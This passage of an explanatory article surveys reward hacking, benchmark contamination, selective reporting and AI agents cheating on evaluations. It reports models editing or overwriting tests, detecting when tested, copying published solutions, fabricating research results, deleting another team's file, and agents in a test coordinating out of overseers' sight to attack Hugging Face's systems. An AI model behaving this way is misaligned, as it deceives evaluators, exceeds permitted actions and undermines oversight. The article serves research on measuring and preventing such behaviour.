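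Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis about the larger experiments, because nobody has measured the quantity in a real language model. It fits the contrast between Zhang's results and the severe cases, but not perfectly. If it were right, errors accepted on a single task should have become rarer, but in two of Zhang's three models they held steady.

How often a model already produces an exploit also affects whether it learns to rely on it, because it can't earn a reward for something it never writes. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to overwrite it, and their true performance stopped improving. Six models were first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their true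 performance collapsed.

Model size explains much less. Egashira and colleagues saw severe damage in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, while Zhang saw almost none at 1.5 billion. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and got nearly the same rise in undeserved credit. A more capable model may find more loopholes, but it can also solve more problems without them, which could be why GPT-5 listed trains so much less often than GPT-5 nano.

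The length of training matters when there is something to exploit. Helff and colleagues would have missed the gap if they had stopped at step 200. In Egashira and colleagues' runs, by contrast, a tolerant verifier was rewarding nearly every wrong answer by step 50. Zhang's runs of 400 steps, and the extension to about 800, are good evidence about small models on short exercises, but they can't rule out a later change in larger models. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

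### Finding and fixing flaws

Developers can search a verifier for flaws before training by *fuzzing* it, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Ray fuzzed three deliberately faulty verifiers by generating wrong answers and collecting those that passed. The verifiers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong commands to other software and 56% of wrong programs. A simple search usually took at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that passed the mathematics verifier.

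Ray then added checks one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the accepted wrong answers in mathematics from 100 of 120 to 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers removed the rest. For code, the verifier had accepted programs that only printed the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value cut the verifier's errors from 55 of 100 to 26, and hidden tests removed the rest. Ray wrote both the faults and the fixes and trained no language model, so the experiment shows how the method works but not how much it would improve a real training run.

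In Zhang's search, the model about to be trained wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward such programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved reward. In Zhang's experiment, though, stronger tests mainly made the reward more accurate and did little to improve the model's ability.

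To predict damage to a model's ability, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend measuring how often a verifier prefers the worse of two answers. The verifier that checked only the decision preferred the worse answer about half the time, no better than chance, and the one that rewarded over-citation did so 21% of the time. A judge based on Claude Haiku had an error rate of 9%, and training with it did no measurable harm. They also found that among verifiers with the same rate of ranking errors, those that scored answers too high did more damage than those that scored them too low.

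When developers can't fix every error in a verifier, Li and colleagues' results suggest starting with the mistakes that the model repeats across many problems. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a verifier. One stopped it from accepting the same wrong answer on every problem, and the other stopped it from accepting a different wrong answer on each problem. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair than with the second, and 38 points higher when the learning rate was tripled.

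An exact verifier can help even if it is impractical to use at every training step. Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, and models that would have leveled off mostly recovered. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Judges are harder to repair because new loopholes keep appearing. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training a judge further on phrases that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses caused by its false positives. But a new search found phrases that made the repaired judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that shows when to stop training and doesn't require a second judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in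 its context. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

### The Qwen team's changing verifiers

Alibaba's Qwen Team has combined several remedies in training its own coding models. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) judges verifiers by three criteria. *Scalability* is whether a verifier is practical to run as many times as training requires. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intention it captures. *Robustness* is whether its verdicts stay reliable on unusual answers and against a model that is learning to exploit it.

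Verifiers need to be fast, faithful to what users want, and hard to exploit, but most meet only two of these requirements. Software tests are fast and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges are fast and can consider more of what users want, but models learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit, but they are far too slow.

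The team trained models on tasks built from real software repairs, much like those in SWE-bench. An AI agent first checked each task for unclear instructions and for tests that didn't match the instructions. It was better at recognizing unclear instructions than mismatched tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

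Better tasks don't stop a model from looking up the answer. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' saved histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. When it reviewed a Qwen-Turbo model's training, it found that the model still retrieved material from the published solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of those attempts, 72.3% passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. The model interfered with the grading software in 8.3% of attempts, of which only 41.5% passed. These are correlations, and the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it was already failing.

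The team therefore monitored the model's actions as well as its final code. With the monitoring and the task filter together, hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, while clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the ordinary score, which counts every passing solution, fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at that score would have rejected a model that solved about 50% more tasks without hacking. The clean figure could still be too high, because it would include any hacks the team failed to detect.

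For other kinds of work, the team used verifiers that depend more on judgment. To grade websites, an agent clicks through the finished page in a browser, because judges that only read the code could be biased by its length. Feedback from real users raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. For long projects, an agent inspects the whole codebase, and training examples it chose worked better than random ones.

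The team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. Its results support this for coding agents, whose tests capture only part of what users want and whose tools give them many ways to earn reward without doing the task, but the conclusion is too broad as a general rule. The rules of Go did not need to change as AlphaGo Zero improved, and Lean's kernel needs bug fixes but no change to what counts as a proof.

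### From reward hacking to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat its verifier may also behave badly in unrelated situations. Zhang cites *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that learned reward hacking can spread into broad misalignment. Zhang doubts that the wrong programs in MBPP carry the same risk, because they look like honest attempts and the effect seems to depend on whether the model's behavior amounts to cheating.

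The most direct remedy is to prevent the hacking with the repairs described above. Another is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers rewrite the training prompts to ask openly for the unwanted behavior. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when told to, making it less likely to cheat in general. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites one study in which the method prevented misconduct from spreading and another in which it reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. It also warns that effective prompts can be hard to choose in advance and that the protection sometimes weakened as training continued.

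## Leaked questions, repeated tuning and selective reporting

A model's score can overstate its ability even when the verifier never makes a mistake. Test questions can leak into the training data. Developers can also train a model on exercises that resemble the test, adjust it many times against the same questions, or publish only the best of many results. Not all of this is cheating, and each problem needs a different remedy.

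### Leaked questions

*Contamination* means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model solves 95% of those and 50% of the rest. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 50 = 59%. If the leaked questions are no easier than the others, it would have scored 50% without the leak. A better model that solves 90% of the other questions gains only 1 point from the same leak, so leaks make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are.

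Many leaks are accidental. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe how they usually happen. Developers who collect text from the web can pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Their fine-tuning examples may also include questions much like the benchmark's. Some developers add test questions to their training data on purpose.

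Developers can search their training data for test questions and delete any they find. The simplest search looks for identical text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that it misses paraphrased questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, which looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

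Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they look for signs of memorization in what a model writes. The result depends heavily on the method. Reddy and Karmakar took 513 questions from MMLU and found 13.8% of them on the web together with their answers. They then hid a word of each question, or one of its wrong options, and asked six models to fill it in. By this test, the models had memorized 72.5% of the questions on average. That is probably far too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

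*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) applied a stricter test to 20 benchmarks and four base models, which are released before most of the later training. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question. Testers normally stop a model once it has answered, but the researchers let it keep writing. They counted the other test questions it then wrote out in full with the correct answers. None of these were in the input, so a complete match is strong evidence that the model had seen the test. Baidu's ERNIE model reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of HumanEval's programming exercises.

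The table shows how much each model recited of HumanEval and of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column counts every recited question as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | GSM8K recited | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
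| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the adjusted score is too harsh because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorized. In the example above, the same adjustment would give 40% to a model whose true score is 50%. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it recited 80.1% of the problems, so it must have solved about 87% of the rest. If those problems are typical, the leak raised its score by only about 5 points. ERNIE may be a capable model, or it may have also trained on the remaining problems without reciting them. Only testing it on new questions could show which, and until then neither ranking is good evidence of its ability.

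The study also repeated an experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model that works as an agent. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests while it was solving the task. Its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. An automatic judge made these counts, and a good model might guess some of the rules without seeing the tests. Schaeffer and Räuker found better evidence in the original experiment, where the model kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it.

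### Writing the test again

The most direct check for leaks is to write new questions of the same kind. Scale AI did this for GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model.

The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

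Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, including nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop further, which suggests that they had memorized part of the test. The best models of the time hardly dropped. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen them, than that their developers had been more careful to keep the test out of the training data. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

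A model that has seen the test can still have real ability. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

### Practicing for the test

Training on exercises that resemble a test can raise the score even if none of the test questions leak. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not regard this as malpractice, but they show that it can make one generation of models look better than another. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted their accuracy A with the formula

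A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point where models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, apparently because the newer ones had already done most of this kind of training. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

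Memorized answers could have produced the same lead, so the researchers looked at two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, on which the newer models had no lead. Testers normally score these by checking which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. The questions were the same in both formats, so this lead must have come from being better at multiple choice rather than from having memorized more answers.

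Whether the correction is appropriate depends on what someone wants to know. A company that needs a model for arithmetic benefits from the practice, so it should look at the uncorrected score. The corrected score is better for judging whether a new design makes better use of computing power, but calculating it requires fine-tuning every model, which outsiders often can't do with commercial ones.

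Testers can look for the effects of practice by making small changes to familiar tasks, which doesn't require fine-tuning. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, does this to 89 coding tasks from DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have come from changes that made the tasks harder.

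### Repeated tuning against one test

A developer who never sees a test's answers can still learn about them from the scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the developer submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. Now nearly all the sheets agree with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and a majority vote on each question produces a combined sheet that scores about 60%. The same method would still get only 50% on new questions.

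Developers do something similar by accident when they try many small changes to a model and keep those that raise its score, because some of the changes only happen to suit the questions in the test.

Competition organizers have faced this problem for years. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, ranks the final results on questions that never affect the public leaderboard. It also limits how often people can submit and how precisely it reports scores, but public scores can still be too high. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals less:

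1. The organizer scores each new submission privately.
2. If it beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, the organizer publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the organizer shows the previous best score again.

With a margin of 5 points, nearly all of the 100 random sheets would get the same reply, so the attacker couldn't tell which ones were slightly better than chance. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n questions, the error in the Ladder's best published score is at most of the order of (log k/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √k by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by only 26%. On data from a real Kaggle contest in which little overfitting had occurred, using the Ladder instead of Kaggle's method left the leaderboard almost unchanged.

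The Ladder is weaker when one person opens many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also can't protect a benchmark whose answers are public, because developers can score their models themselves as often as they like.

### Why image benchmarks held up

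Repeated tuning has sometimes done far less damage than the theory allows. Researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on two public tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both tests by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed.

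Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If the models had mainly been fitting the old test images, these improvements would have carried over only in part, so Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images. The attack with random sheets shows what someone can do by trying to extract the answers, but researchers who were trying to build better classifiers mostly found changes that also worked on new images.

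Moritz Hardt worked on both the Ladder and the study of test practice. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but that the scores themselves don't carry over even to similar tests. Language models make the rankings less reliable too, because nobody outside a company knows how much the company trained its model for the test. Hardt compares ranking models this way to preferring a weaker student who crammed for the exam. When a ranking averages over many tests, including a few weak models can also change the order of the best ones.

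Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but "not unfixable". One repair he proposes is giving every model the same practice, which should do more to restore rankings than to restore absolute scores.

Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, makes a similar distinction but is more cautious about rankings. A benchmark can be a compass, showing developers which version of a model is better, without certifying that the model is ready for use. Koyejo takes the ImageNet result as proof that rankings can survive a new test, not that they always will. A developer misled by a poor compass usually wastes a training run, but a misleading certificate can expose people who had no say in the test to an unsafe product.

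### The best of 27 versions

Companies can also choose which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million votes on Chatbot Arena and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model, see the results and publish only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

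Suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Their measured ratings still differ by luck, and the highest will be about two standard errors too high on average, because the highest of 27 independent normal values averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Any one version has a 2% chance of being that lucky, but the chance that at least one of the 27 will be is 46%.

With 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, so luck adds about 13 points to the best of 27 versions and about 14 to the best of 50. Arena, the organization that runs the site, estimated about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes in its reply to the paper. It added that the excess disappears as visitors vote on the released model. If the old votes stay in the calculation, another 3,000 votes would halve the excess.

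Singh and colleagues suggest a much larger effect, but their evidence for its size is weak. In one place they say their simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another they say about 50 points from twenty. In its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena also argues that a company gains no unfair advantage by finding a version that really is better.

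They also tried the method on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher rating benefits from that noise.

New votes also can't correct for a model version that voters prefer even though it is no more capable. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

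Companies that test more versions also collect more visitors' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data with different shares of Arena requests. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that a model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change.

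Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product. Arena's own simulation confirms that picking the best of many versions inflates a rating, so the two sides disagree most about the size of the effect.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and allowing each company perhaps three private versions at a time. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows several private versions and sends their results only to the company. It labels a rating as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and it removes a model that was released early to the public on the site if the final version differs. These rules address lucky ratings and switched models, but the public still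 can't see how many versions a company tried.

### Private and regularly renewed tests

Keeping the questions secret protects a test against leaks and makes tuning harder, but good secret questions take a lot of work to write and check. For GSM1k, people wrote 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the answer, and only 1,419 passed that check. A final audit reduced the number to 1,375, and the researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

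Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because researchers usually have to send them to a company's servers to test its commercial model. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies didn't normally train on such requests, but they kept some extra problems back in case the others leaked. A secret test is also harder for outsiders to audit. If only its creators had been able to read the tasks in SWE-bench, the faults OpenAI found might have gone unnoticed.

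Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from a leak, but scores may then fall because the new questions are harder. A program can easily generate new versions of a problem by changing its numbers. A model can't solve these with memorized answers, but such problems test only a small part of a subject.

### Specializing in what is tested

Even when a test's questions stay secret, developers who know which kinds of task it contains can neglect other skills. A company that knows a leaderboard tests English and Python has little reason to improve its model's Swahili. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which a tester announces how it will choose tasks and a developer then decides what to train for. The paper proves that if the tester always uses the same published tasks, and these don't cover everything that matters to society, the developer's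 best choice can differ from the best model for society.

The tester can do better by choosing tasks at random from a private collection. The developer then has to prepare for any task that might be in it, possibly including some the tester has never thought of. This method works only to the extent that the developer's guesses about what the collection contains match what people need.

A random test needs enough tasks to give a precise score, but the developer learns more about the collection each time. If the tester uses k tasks per round, the variance of the score is roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks. After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss to society from specialization is at most

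4B · kt/(kt + F)

where F is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference between two models on any one task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 per round, this limit reaches 9% of its maximum after five rounds and 50% after fifty. With five tasks per round, it reaches only 20% after fifty rounds, but the scores have twice the standard error.

Writing new questions of the same kinds doesn't solve this, because the developer can still learn what those kinds are. Truong and colleagues conclude that testers must keep adding kinds of task that their test has missed. Their argument assumes that developers care only about the published score, but companies also need satisfied customers, which gives them some reason to train more broadly.

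There is some evidence of narrow ability in models from early 2026. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but in five obscure languages no model solved more than 11%, even when it could run its program and correct the errors. These languages can in principle express the same solutions, but their designers made them deliberately awkward. One has only eight commands, and another consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A human programmer who is fluent in Python would also struggle with them, so the gap reflects both a lack of practice and the difficulty of the languages.

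## Agents that cheat during the test

Leaks, practice and selective reporting come from developers' choices, but an AI agent can also raise its own score during a test, because it can run programs, read files and often search the web. It may copy a published solution or interfere with the program that grades its work. METR calls it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. Models probably learn to do this from training with verifiers that rewarded similar shortcuts.

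### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol used its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its report on Sol that the model cheated on tasks and made up research results.

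The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The longest time in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every 131 days.

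Suppose a model attempts a long task eight times. It passes two runs and fails two without cheating, and it passes the other four by cheating. According to Transformer, METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a success rate of 25% here. That rate is correct only if the model would have failed all four of those runs without cheating, so the rule underrates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved.

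Counting the four runs as successes gives 75%, but this credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out gives 50%, which is correct only if the model would have done as well in those runs without cheating as it did in the others. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, 50% is too high. In Sol's case, leaving out the runs also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, so the interval became extremely wide.

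Any cheating that METR missed counts as an honest success under all three rules. Even 11.3 hours isn't a firm lower limit, because extra successes on short tasks can lower the fitted horizon, as Barry's test with Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post because it drew on confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

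### How often models cheat

Cheating was already common in some of METR's tests a year earlier. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it cheated in every run. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. The tasks were also harder and used a different scaffold, so METR could not be sure why o3 cheated more there.

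Misunderstanding what the user wants doesn't explain all of this cheating. After o3 planned one of these shortcuts, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, even though it paid people more for higher scores.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, July 2026) found a much higher rate in an audit of 22 models. Each model attempted 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition problems. Each puzzle requires breaking into a program or cracking a cipher to find a secret string called a flag. The models could search the web, where competitors often publish their solutions afterward. A model judge and a pattern-matching program checked every run for cheating, and people reviewed the cases that remained unclear.

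The models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). The researchers found signs of cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%), nearly always a search for the solution. Counting those passes as failures lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating. Of the 22 models, 21 cheated at least once.

"Cheating" is a debatable word for this behavior, because the instructions in these runs did not forbid looking up solutions. The higher pass rate still overstates how well the models can hack. The lower rate may understate it, because the researchers flagged any search that named the competition, even if the model never found a solution.

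Kouremetis and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction not to look up the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had passed 19 puzzles the first time, but only 8 without cheating. With the instruction, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Chance can change a model's result by about four puzzles, so the rise from 8 to 20 is strong evidence that Opus 4.8 could solve many of the puzzles it had cheated on. Counting cheating as failure gave it a success rate of 35% in the first test, compared with 87% in the second.

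With the instruction, Qwen 3.6 Max's total passes fell from 12 to 8, while its honest passes fell from 7 to 6. It may have been unable to solve most of the puzzles it had cheated on, in which case counting them as failures was correct. Testers can't know whether a model could have solved a puzzle honestly until they run it again without the shortcut.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, searched its own records in late 2025 and found four runs in which a model solved a puzzle by finding the answer online. Kouremetis and colleagues put this at about 0.3% of the records, and cite another audit in which 3.4% of successful runs involved cheating. They attribute their higher rate partly to a wider definition of cheating and partly to not forbidding it in their first set of runs. They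 also counted failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found to be much more common than successful ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested some of the same models on its own hacking tasks, which come with explicit limits. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside those limits or breaks a rule. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least once. The table compares the July audit's rates with AISI's, which are based on 475 runs per model and come from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model attempted to cheat.

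| Model | AISI | July audit, no rule | July audit, rule | July audit, rule and threat of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

The instructions changed each model's cheating rate by a factor of five or more. They also affect comparisons between companies. Opus 4.7 cheated least of the three in AISI's tests, but twice as often as GPT-5.5 in the July audit when there was no rule. AISI's rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, lower than for GPT-5.4, although on METR's own tasks Sol had the highest rate METR had detected in a public model. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor misses some cases.

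The newest comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, covers ordinary office and software work. The security company opened it in December 2026, and it lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that large is not due to chance, but small gaps may be. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

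Gray Swan's definition includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A tester who looked only for copied answers or interference with the grader would not count that run. The 0.8% for Astra and the 37.1% in the July audit come from different tasks and definitions, and the first is a share of all runs while the second is a share of passes. They therefore don't show that cheating fell by a factor of nearly fifty in five months.

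### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Most of these counts depend on someone's judgment of what a model did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids relying on such judgment by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. For example, the task may be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. The model has instructions to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. A model that follows these instructions should score zero, so the pass rate measures how often a model cheats.

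ImpossibleBench includes two altered versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version changes a single expected result in the tests so that it conflicts with the task description, and GPT-5 passed 76% of these tasks. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, and GPT-5 passed 54%. The second figure is better evidence of cheating, because a model might interpret a single odd test as what the user wants, but a program can pass two contradictory tests only through some trick.

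Some models edited the tests even though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected when it was being tested, or that gave a different answer the second time it received the same input. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. On short programming puzzles with one altered result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relation between capability and cheating. ImpossibleBench measures what a model does when it can't succeed honestly, so GPT-5's 54% cheating rate there doesn't mean that half of its passes on the ordinary benchmark involved cheating.

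### Full marks for no work

How much a model can gain by cheating depends on the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to attack benchmarks. It studies how a benchmark grades answers, lists the weaknesses, and writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing any of the tasks. The program must use the benchmark's normal entry point and only the information and actions available to a model under test.

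BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known agent benchmarks without solving a single task. It found 219 flaws in total. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could read them. Others accepted results from a part of the system the agent could change. SWE-bench Verified has the second problem. CAISI had noted that the benchmark's grader restores the original test files, so a model can't cheat by editing them, but Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can leave behind other changes that make every test appear to pass.

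These results show what a determined attacker could score, but not how developers obtained their published scores. Wang and colleagues cite one model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the project's saved history.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in software to obtain a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

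Many of these agents had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible, since the weakness the agents had to use could not be exploited. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They held back from submitting these flags because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built that check, and the flags would have passed.

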